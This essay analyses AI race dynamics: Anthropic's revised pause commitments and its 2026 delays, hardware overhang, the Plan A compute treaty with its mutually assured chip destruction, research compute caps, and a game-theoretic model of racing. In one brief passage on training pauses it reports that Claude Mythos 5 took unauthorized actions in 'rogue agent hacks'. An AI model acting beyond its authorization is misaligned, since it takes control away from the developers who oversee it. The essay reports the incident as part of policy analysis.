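Evaluators inside Anthropic can't see what its competitors are about to build. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. A company that has to wait only while it believes it is ahead has an incentive to doubt its lead.

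### What did Anthropic promise before?

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. The policy divided AI capabilities into levels, set out the protections each level would need, and committed Anthropic to pausing if those protections weren't ready in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with the current one, which depends on competitors.

Anthropic's old commitment was less firm than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if any competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make the case to the US government for regulation.

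Both policies allowed Anthropic to take account of competitors, but the default changed. Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could weaken if competitors did not have them. It now starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought the old policy gave the company a reason to hide danger, because admitting that a model had reached a new level could force it to pause.

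Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but later saw it more positively. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also like Anthropic's new public risk reports, which cover important models that it uses only internally. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report may not cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have.

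They also report that some people no longer trust Anthropic's commitments. Many had understood the old promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic rewrote that expensive commitment before having to keep it, and may do the same with the new promise.

The new promise is still more believable than the old one, which could have required Anthropic to stop when it had no lead and would have fallen behind. Anthropic now has to stop only if it has a lead, when stopping would harm it least. But the leading American companies are usually so close together that the new promise may never apply.

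### What have companies actually done?

Anthropic has delayed several things in 2026, and some news reports treated them as the same. Fortune's headline and Johnson both said the six-week delay was to a model's release, but it was to the training of the next model. The table separates what Anthropic held back from what it could keep doing.

| Measure | What Anthropic held back | What could continue |
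|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April | Access for the general public | Anthropic's own use of the model, and its research |
| Pause after two incidents in July | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Other training and research |
| Limits on the internal use of one frontier model | Full use by employees | Testing and limited use |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Public launches | Development and internal use |
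| Pretraining delay, November to January | One large training run | Experiments and work on existing models |
| 14-day waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | The same research with older models |

Delaying a release costs money but need not shrink the developer's lead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amodei wrote in June that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Keeping such a model from the public gives people time to fix their software. It also makes the model harder for rivals to distill, so the leader could end up further ahead. The same is true of the current pause in general releases, which will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. These precautions against misuse are useful, but they are little evidence of whether Anthropic would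 give up its position to work on alignment.

Delaying training is closer to spending the lead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic was the second leading company to admit to such a pause, after OpenAI. These pauses show that companies will interrupt training for at least a few weeks when something has visibly gone wrong.

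The six-week delay to pretraining is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls the delay "very substantial", but Anthropic continued most of its research, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If Anthropic had stopped everything, six weeks would have used up half of a three-month lead.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing for six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent that time improving them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably say so. Anthropic says it will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension that let a rival catch up would be much stronger evidence than the first six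 weeks that Anthropic is willing to spend its lead on safety.

**Slowing research** would use up the lead most directly, and Anthropic has done a little of this. It has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and similar work, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If these employees make up a tenth of the labor in its capability research, which is only a guess, software progress would slow by about 6% under Greenblatt's formula. At that rate, a company three months ahead of a rival with steady progress would take about four years to lose its lead.

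The 14-day waiting period also slows research slightly. It applies to each new model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The US government forced some of the longest delays in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays show that governments can hold a model back, but they are not evidence that a company would choose to do so.

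On this evidence, Anthropic would probably delay its next model by several weeks for safety. No leading company has yet shown that it would stop all capability research for months and let a rival catch up.

### Money and staff

Waiting is expensive for a fast-growing company, and the cost rises quickly with the length of the wait. If a pause completely stopped the eightfold yearly revenue growth that Todd found, the company would have about a fifth less revenue after six weeks than it would otherwise have had, and about two-thirds less after six months. Revenue would probably still grow somewhat, since customers would keep finding uses for existing models.

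Investors also put $81 billion into Anthropic when it went public in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Before the offering, Karpf wrote that Amodei's concern about AI was probably genuine but clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

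Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Investors may have thought better security was worth six weeks, or that the delay would cost very little. Rumors that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may also have influenced them. The rise is weak evidence of how they would react to a six-month pause, especially if a competitor overtook Anthropic during it.

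Employees push companies both to spend a lead on safety and to keep racing. More than a thousand people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Some employees have left over safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company that ignored such employees could lose many of its safety researchers. But employees who own shares lose money if the company falls behind, and those who joined to build the most capable models may not want to spend half a year testing old ones.

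### Good reasons for not stopping

Some of the pressure not to delay comes from the good that AI could do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. To someone who expects such cures, each month of delay means more deaths that AI could have prevented. Carlsmith's calculation suggests that a delay can still save more lives than are lost by waiting, if it reduces the risk from AI by even a fraction of a percentage point. But to wait for that reason, a developer has to believe that the delay is reducing the risk.

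A developer may also believe that the world is safer with its own AI than with anyone else's. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By that estimate, dropping out would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

That is a good argument against dropping out but a poor one against pausing with a lead, because a leader that resumes in time still gets there first. If a three-month pause raises Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to 85%, and the chance of success if it is overtaken is 60%, it should pause as long as the pause creates less than a 20% chance of being overtaken. At exactly 20%, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%, the same as without the pause. But nearly every company is likely to think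 its own AI would be the safest, and a company that overestimates how much safer will be too afraid of being overtaken.

### Does a leader make other companies safer?

Amodei also wants Anthropic to stay in front because its strategy is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. He says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

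He says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can push the others harder to improve. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, because a better model shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. In his view, Anthropic has handled this conflict imperfectly, but its record supports the strategy. He says it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right.

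Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic makes others race toward safer practices, but also toward superintelligence. He believes even the safest company is not nearly safe enough, which would make Anthropic's effect harmful on balance. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can lead the race to the top from second place, though with less force.

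There is good evidence that one company can influence the others. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety policy of this kind. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that the policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic didn't need a lead to start its most widely copied safety practice, which supports Mowshowitz on the last point. When it published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model.

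A developer's influence can also make other developers less careful. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will see Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything in return.

The race to the top also gives a leader a reason not to spend its lead. If Anthropic believes its good influence depends on being in front, it will expect to lose that influence if it pauses and others catch up. Yet stopping may be the practice the field most needs someone to demonstrate. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Restraint that required no sacrifice from the leader would probably persuade fewer people.

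### Would a developer wait if it had no rivals?

Competition explains much of the hurry, but a developer could be in a hurry even without rivals. Suppose a project builds a limited AI system that somehow stops every rival, so competition no longer limits how long it can spend deciding what goals to give a superintelligence. The people in charge may still have little time, because they may lose control of the project.

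Suppose a leading developer's members must approve the final design of its AI by a two-thirds vote. The present plan has 70% support, but that falls by one percentage point a year because newer members prefer another plan. The present plan can still pass after three years, with 67%, but not after four. Its supporters know that more study might reveal a serious flaw. But if they wait too long, other people will choose the AI's goals, so they may prefer to accept the risk and go ahead now.

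A chief executive who expects the board to dismiss him, or a government that expects to lose an election, could rush in the same way. The pressure could be worse for AI than for most projects, because whoever sets the goals of a superintelligence might set them permanently. The example doesn't show how often this would happen, and a project with wide agreement about its goals might avoid it. But it shows that a project can have less time to work than its lead over outsiders. The formula for leads includes only how long the follower needs, and people inside the project may be in more of a hurry than that.

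The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not slow down after it lost its main rival. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place about ten weeks later. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

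Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons when the German threat disappeared. He wrote in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared that leaving would hurt their careers. There was also political pressure to move quickly, because President Truman wanted the test results in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the day after the test.

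An AI company with a clear lead could keep going, much as the Manhattan Project did. Its employees may have joined to make sure that a careful developer built advanced AI first, but by the time the company is clearly ahead, they will have other reasons to continue. They will want to see whether the next model works, help cure patients and satisfy investors. A new rival can also replace the original one, as Japan and, for some officials, the Soviet Union replaced Germany. An American company well ahead of its American competitors can still worry about China.

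The comparison has other weaknesses. The United States was still at war, so the bomb had an immediate military use, and nobody had promised to stop if Germany turned out to have no bomb. The scientists could leave, but only the government could pause the project, whereas Anthropic's leaders can pause their own and have said in writing when they would.

The most important difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that a delay could make AI safer. A few more months of research would not have made the bomb much safer for its builders, because the main danger was what governments would do with it. The danger of a misaligned AI is that it will do things its developers never intended, and more research might prevent that. An AI developer therefore has a much better reason to wait than Los Alamos had, as long as its leaders believe their own system could be dangerous.

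## What happens if AI progress is slowed while compute keeps growing?

Companies and governments that slow AI progress usually let chip production continue. While the best models stay the same, chips get cheaper, new data centers open and researchers keep finding better methods. When the slowdown ends, developers can use all of this at once, so AI may advance very quickly for a while. Some people call the stored-up computing power a hardware overhang and conclude that a pause gains little, or even makes AI more dangerous.

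People use the term "hardware overhang" for two situations. In the first, which is how AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term, the world already has enough chips to run many copies of a powerful AI system when someone writes the software. Suppose the first AI system that can do a researcher's job needs 100 chips, and the company that builds it has a million. The company can run 10,000 AI researchers on the first day. If the system needed all million chips, the company could run only one.

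In the other situation, a restriction has kept training runs small while chips improved. Once the restriction ends, developers can suddenly train much bigger models. Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" this way in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. A long pause could lead to both a sudden jump in what the best model can do and enough chips to run a huge number of copies of it.

### The case for building AI while chips are scarce

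This worry predates large language models. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI, and Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes its conclusions. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will appear when the richest projects can barely afford to run it. They will have few chips left over for copies, so further progress can be only about as fast as improvements in chips. If software limits AI, chips will be powerful enough years before the software is ready, and whoever finds the missing idea can run many copies immediately.

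They therefore expected human-level AI to take off gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. Sandberg thought a sudden takeoff would leave little time to make AI safe and would reward people who cut corners. Salamon (2011) also listed hardware that is already available among the reasons to expect a fast transition after human-level AI.

Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing, as one possible precaution, but he asked, "who would want to slow down Moore's law?" The other way to avoid an overhang is to build advanced AI sooner, before there are so many chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 that many people at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come soon and take off slowly, partly because an early arrival would probably mean "less of a compute overhang". If that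 is right, a pause would replace gradual progress now with a dangerous jump later.

Altman then tried to get as many chips as possible. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* later noted that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. A person can want both early AI and more chips without contradiction, but more chips remove the scarcity that was supposed to keep the takeoff slow.

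Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument itself in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think scarce chips would not keep progress gradual for long. An AI system that needed a large share of the world's computing power might find much more efficient methods, and then the same chips could run a thousand such systems. Efficiency has plenty of room to improve, since a data center uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

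They also point out that training a model takes far more chips than running it, and that those chips become available when training ends. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that eight could run one copy, so the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. Every big training run therefore creates an overhang of chips for running AI, even when AI progress is fast.

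### How far could AI jump after a pause?

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years. Without the ban, effective compute in the largest runs would have grown about fifteenfold a year, or 3,375-fold in all. How much of this growth developers can recover when the ban ends depends on what kept improving during it. The table uses the growth rates from earlier examples: 1.49-fold a year for computing power per dollar, threefold for software efficiency and fourfold for a leading company's chips.

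| What continues during a three-year ban | Possible jump in effective compute | Progress recovered at once | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 36 months |
| Chips get cheaper, but budgets stay the same | 3.3× | 5 months | 31 months |
| The same, and software improves | 89× | 20 months | 16 months |
| The company quadruples its chips every year, and software improves | 1,728× | 33 months | 3 months |

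People who worry about overhangs have the last row in mind. It requires companies to keep buying chips at full speed for three years without being allowed to train bigger models on them. They would probably buy fewer. Investors would lose some enthusiasm, and new researchers might choose other fields. But customers would keep finding uses for existing models, and companies would probably finish the data centers they had already started.

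The table also makes catching up look too easy. Developers find some software improvements only by training big models, so software would improve more slowly under a ban. A company also can't start a huge training run the day the ban ends unless it has planned for one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold expansion in compute adds about a year of preparation. Stein-Perlman adds that a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations goes better if the developer did one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. Better models also bring in money, data and talent, and speed up research, all of which help developers make further progress. A paused industry would miss some of these benefits.

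A pause could still be useful even if developers later caught up completely. If a dangerous system was 18 months away, a three-year ban would delay it by at least 18 months. But developers would then go through the intermediate models very quickly, with little time to study each one. Stein-Perlman considers this a serious drawback because he thinks time is most valuable shortly before dangerous systems arrive. How serious it is depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

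### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies. He searched for cases where steady growth paused because of an outside cause and then rapidly returned to the old trend, but found no good example.

The land speed record is the closest example of progress catching up after a pause. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. Then it rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite get back to its old trend. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it had also produced the jet engine. Private buyers could get jet engines only after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record.

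Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Optical cable performance stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, and then it caught up completely. Alcohol production must have become more efficient in other countries during Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933), but Americans drank less afterward than before. Advocates of nuclear power think looser regulation could cut construction costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect costs to fall to where the old trend would have put them by now.

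This is fairly good evidence that technologies don't usually catch up quickly after a slowdown. It is weaker evidence about AI, because compute matters so much to AI and a developer can copy new software onto every chip it owns in a day, much faster than anyone could put jet engines into every car. The land speed record is also the case that most resembles AI. Engines kept improving because the military wanted them for other uses, much as chips might keep improving during a ban because companies want them to serve customers.

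A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly. Heninger notes that governments rarely repeal a regulation completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced it the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. Stein-Perlman suggests planning from the start how the restriction will end, for example by gradually raising a limit on training compute.

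International agreements can end much more abruptly than domestic rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty has since expired. An overhang is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty that holds AI back for many years than for a domestic rule that governments loosen slowly.

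### Plan A: hold back software and build more chips

The most detailed proposal for such a treaty would deliberately build up an enormous overhang. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, a strategy it calls Plan A. The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours.

Under Plan A, the United States and China find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centers that each can inspect. Companies must publish their research methods, and regulators decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Publication should also slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy immediately. Meanwhile, the world keeps building chips. Until the planned pause in the mid-2030s, AI improves mostly because developers train bigger models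 with familiar methods.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons for preferring more chips to new software. He suspects that a bigger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier than the last one, while a new design could break the methods that kept the old one under control. Spare chips also make it practical to use a safe design that needs more compute. If it needs ten times as much as an unsafe one, a country that will have ten times as many chips in a year or two can still use it. Compute growth is also easier to reverse, because developers can switch off a data center but can't uninvent an algorithm.

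Another reason is that a secret project can copy a new idea much more easily than it can get millions of chips. In the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips when the world has about 200 million. If progress depends mostly on chips, the secret project will fall far behind.

### What if the deal breaks down?

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought thinks Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings.

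In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, to roughly 100 times its 2030 level. It then grows more slowly, by another factor of about 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast and take about two weeks. If the deal lasted until 2040, after four tenfold increases, the same explosion would go 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 times as fast and take about 14 hours.

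These figures depend heavily on how much extra chips speed up research. A fivefold speedup for every tenfold increase in compute means research speed grows with compute to the power of about 0.7. In Greenblatt's formula, the power is 0.45 if extra chips only help with experiments and 1 if they also increase AI labor in the same proportion.

| Power | Time for a one-year explosion, with 100× the compute | With 10,000× the compute |
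|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 46 days | 6 days |
| 0.7 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1 | 4 days | 53 minutes |

The shortest times are hard to believe because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra chips don't always speed them up. If 5% of the original year's work couldn't go any faster, the explosion would take at least 18 days no matter how many chips there were. But governments could do very little in 18 days, so Davidson's point holds even if his estimates are much too low.

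Under the deal, banned methods accumulate along with chips. Companies publish methods they aren't allowed to use, so a country that broke the deal could put them all to work immediately. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and any of them might rush to start one for fear that another was about to.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson admits that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But a shortage of compute might have prevented any software-driven explosion and kept the risk of extinction at only 10%. In that case, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't have existed without it.

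### Would countries destroy their own chips?

The AI Futures Project expected this problem and proposes making the new chips easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centers somewhere China could reach them, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its home territory, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before.

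Enforcement of a deal to slow AI progress would have to work very quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a few days' delay in noticing it could be too long. The country that broke the deal might also copy its new models to another site before losing its data centers.

Davidson worries most that nobody would go through with the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first. The same reluctance would work against Plan A, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. To keep the rival from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the world's physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040 but would have only about a tenth as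 much after the destruction. To get around this reluctance, Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval.

Kokotajlo replied to 80,000 Hours that destroying the chips is meant to be costly, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's chips over every trade dispute. He expects countries to go through with it only if they are terrified, and he accepts that they might let a rival go ahead if the danger looked small. They could misjudge the danger, but in his view the world would still have gained several years to study AI and argue about the evidence.

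That is a reasonable argument for choosing Plan A over no plan, but a weaker one for choosing it over a plan with fewer chips, which might gain the same years and be less dangerous if it broke down.

### Is it better to hold back chips?

Davidson would instead have governments ban new data centers and chip factories first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, companies would have to build the chips before they could use them, which takes years. Governments may also find this kind of deal easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project's own *Additional research for Plan A* says a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce than the published one. Inspectors can count chip factories, but they would have trouble deciding whether a new training method was a small convenience or a dangerous advance.

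Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give some reason to expect that limiting chips would slow AI. In their model, the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14. But they assume that software can't keep accelerating without more compute. If that is wrong, a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen on the chips that already exist. A ban on new chips would make the explosion slower than under a broken Plan A but wouldn't prevent it, so governments would still need to limit software research.

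Davidson also concedes that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than changing the software. Developers with few chips might turn to more efficient models whose reasoning people can't read, and new methods can leak to secret projects. He suggests improving security and developing methods that work well only with huge numbers of chips or on special hardware that a secret project wouldn't have.

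He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but prefers to start by limiting chips because governments can build more later if they need them, whereas destroying chips they have already built would be very hard. This is a good argument, but software has the same problem. If a company discovers a dangerous method while governments are limiting chips, they can't make everyone forget it. Kokotajlo called Davidson's approach "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it.

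One commenter on *AI 2040* suggested going further and destroying the factories that make advanced chips, the machines inside them and the equipment that makes those machines. He thought rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give countries time to repair a broken agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many.

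### Caps on compute for AI research

Governments could also let companies have their chips but limit how many they use for research. Kokotajlo suggests capping research and training at 20% of a frontier company's compute, with the rest used to serve customers. He guesses that these companies now use about half their compute for research, and that the cap would slow AI progress by 25 to 50%. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. Cutting research's share from 50% to 20% leaves 40% as much research compute, and 0.4<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 0.66, so software progress would be about a third slower. It would slow more if companies also ran fewer AI researchers. Customers would benefit from lower prices and more chips to serve them.

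A cap like this still leaves an overhang, since a company could move its chips back to research as soon as the cap ended. But the overhang wouldn't grow, because going from 20% back to 50% multiplies research compute by 2.5 whether the cap lasted one year or five. The overhang would grow under a rule that froze research compute at its present amount. If a company's total compute quadrupled every year, its research compute could jump 16-fold when the freeze ended after two years, and 64-fold after three. The freeze slows research much more while it lasts, so governments would have to decide whether that extra slowdown is worth the larger jump afterward.

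Kokotajlo thinks a cap would be fairly easy to enforce because inspectors would only need a rough idea of what each data center was doing. That is probably true for large training runs, but less so for AI research agents, whose activity looks much like customer use from outside. A company could count its own research agents as customers, or sell access to a subsidiary that did the research. The rule would need to define research clearly, and inspectors would need access to the company's records.

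### What about a single leader that pauses?

A pause by one company doesn't create the kind of overhang that Plan A would, because the company's rivals keep training bigger models on their own chips. If the company also stops buying chips, its rivals may buy the ones it would have bought.

The company can still build up a small overhang of its own. At fifteenfold annual growth, effective compute grows about fourfold in six months, so even if the company kept buying chips and improving its methods throughout a six-month pause, its next model would make only about a fourfold jump. For a six-week pause, the increase would be less than 1.4-fold. Worries about a huge leap after a pause apply to agreements that last for years, and they give a company with a lead of a few months little reason not to use that lead to pause.

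Stein-Perlman points out that how fast a company can progress after a pause determines both how much overhang the pause creates and how much of its lead the company loses. Suppose a company six months ahead stops for six months. If it can only resume at its old speed, it has lost its whole lead, but there is no sudden jump. If it can quickly return to where it would have been, it regains most of its lead, but has to rush through six months of progress to do so. A critic of pauses therefore can't argue both that a company will lose its whole lead and that it will quickly jump to where it would have been without the pause.

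A leader that can scale up quickly after a pause therefore has less to lose by pausing than subtracting the length of the pause from its lead suggests. But it would be scaling up just as its rival drew level, when it had the strongest reason to skip its safety tests. To guard against this, it could decide before the pause how fast to scale up afterward, and test each new model before training the next, though the more carefully it did this, the less of its lead it would regain.

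## Does competing for a lead make AI development less safe?

Two companies that both want to avoid a disaster can still push each other into taking bigger risks. If one skips a month of safety testing, the other has to skip a month too or fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. It supports part of the argument about leads, because the further ahead the leader is, the more care it can take. But the model leaves out how the leader got ahead. Trying to get ahead can make rivals more hostile, and in the model more hostility can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

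### How the race model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *h*, and a disaster at 0, where *h* is the team's hostility toward rivals. A team with *h* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *h* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

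Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose. If they all know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team, Δ, divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = Δ ÷ *h*

Suppose complete safety would delay a project by ten months, so a one-month lead is Δ = 0.1. Suppose also that hostility is 0.8 and the leader plans to spend five months on safety, so *s* = 0.5. The follower could win by spending slightly less than four months on safety. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

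The leader and follower stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. To win at that point, the follower would have to cut its own level to 0.025, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025). The leader spends about five weeks on safety, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%.

With a six-month lead, the leader's safety level is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The leader spends seven and a half months on safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

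| Lead over the second team | Chance of disaster, hostility 0.8 | Chance of disaster, hostility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 87.5% | 75% |
| 3 months | 62.5% | 25% |
| 6 months | 25% | 0% |
| 8 months | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages mean little, since nobody can measure hostility on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the formula, halving hostility helps as much as doubling the lead. Reducing the time needed for complete safety also helps. If it took five months instead of ten, a three-month lead would count as 0.6 instead of 0.3, and at the higher level of hostility the chance of disaster would fall from 62.5% to 25%. Doubling a lead through chips alone is very expensive because it requires squaring the leader's compute advantage.

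### More rivals, and knowing where they stand

The next table applies the paper's formulas to races in which teams can be up to 20 months apart in capability and hostility is 0.8.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 35% | 60% |

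Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. In this example, the average lead is 6.7 months with two teams and 3.3 months with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and their capabilities differ widely. Then only the weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

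Knowing more about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is likely to have taken risks only if all the teams are weak. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, two strong teams that are closely matched will take risks too. But when hostility between teams is low, openness can be safer than secrecy.

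### When luck decides part of the race

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, two countries race, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)</sup>)

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the countries' scores after subtracting safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small difference is. If the first country's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 65% of the time when *m* is 6 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

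Races are usually more dangerous when small differences are decisive, because cutting corners then has more effect on who wins. The role of luck also affects whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, it was more dangerous only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, openness mainly let weak countries see that they were too far behind for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

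They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race shows that openness can also speed up a race. The United States did not hurry its satellite program until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, then launched its own satellite four months later.

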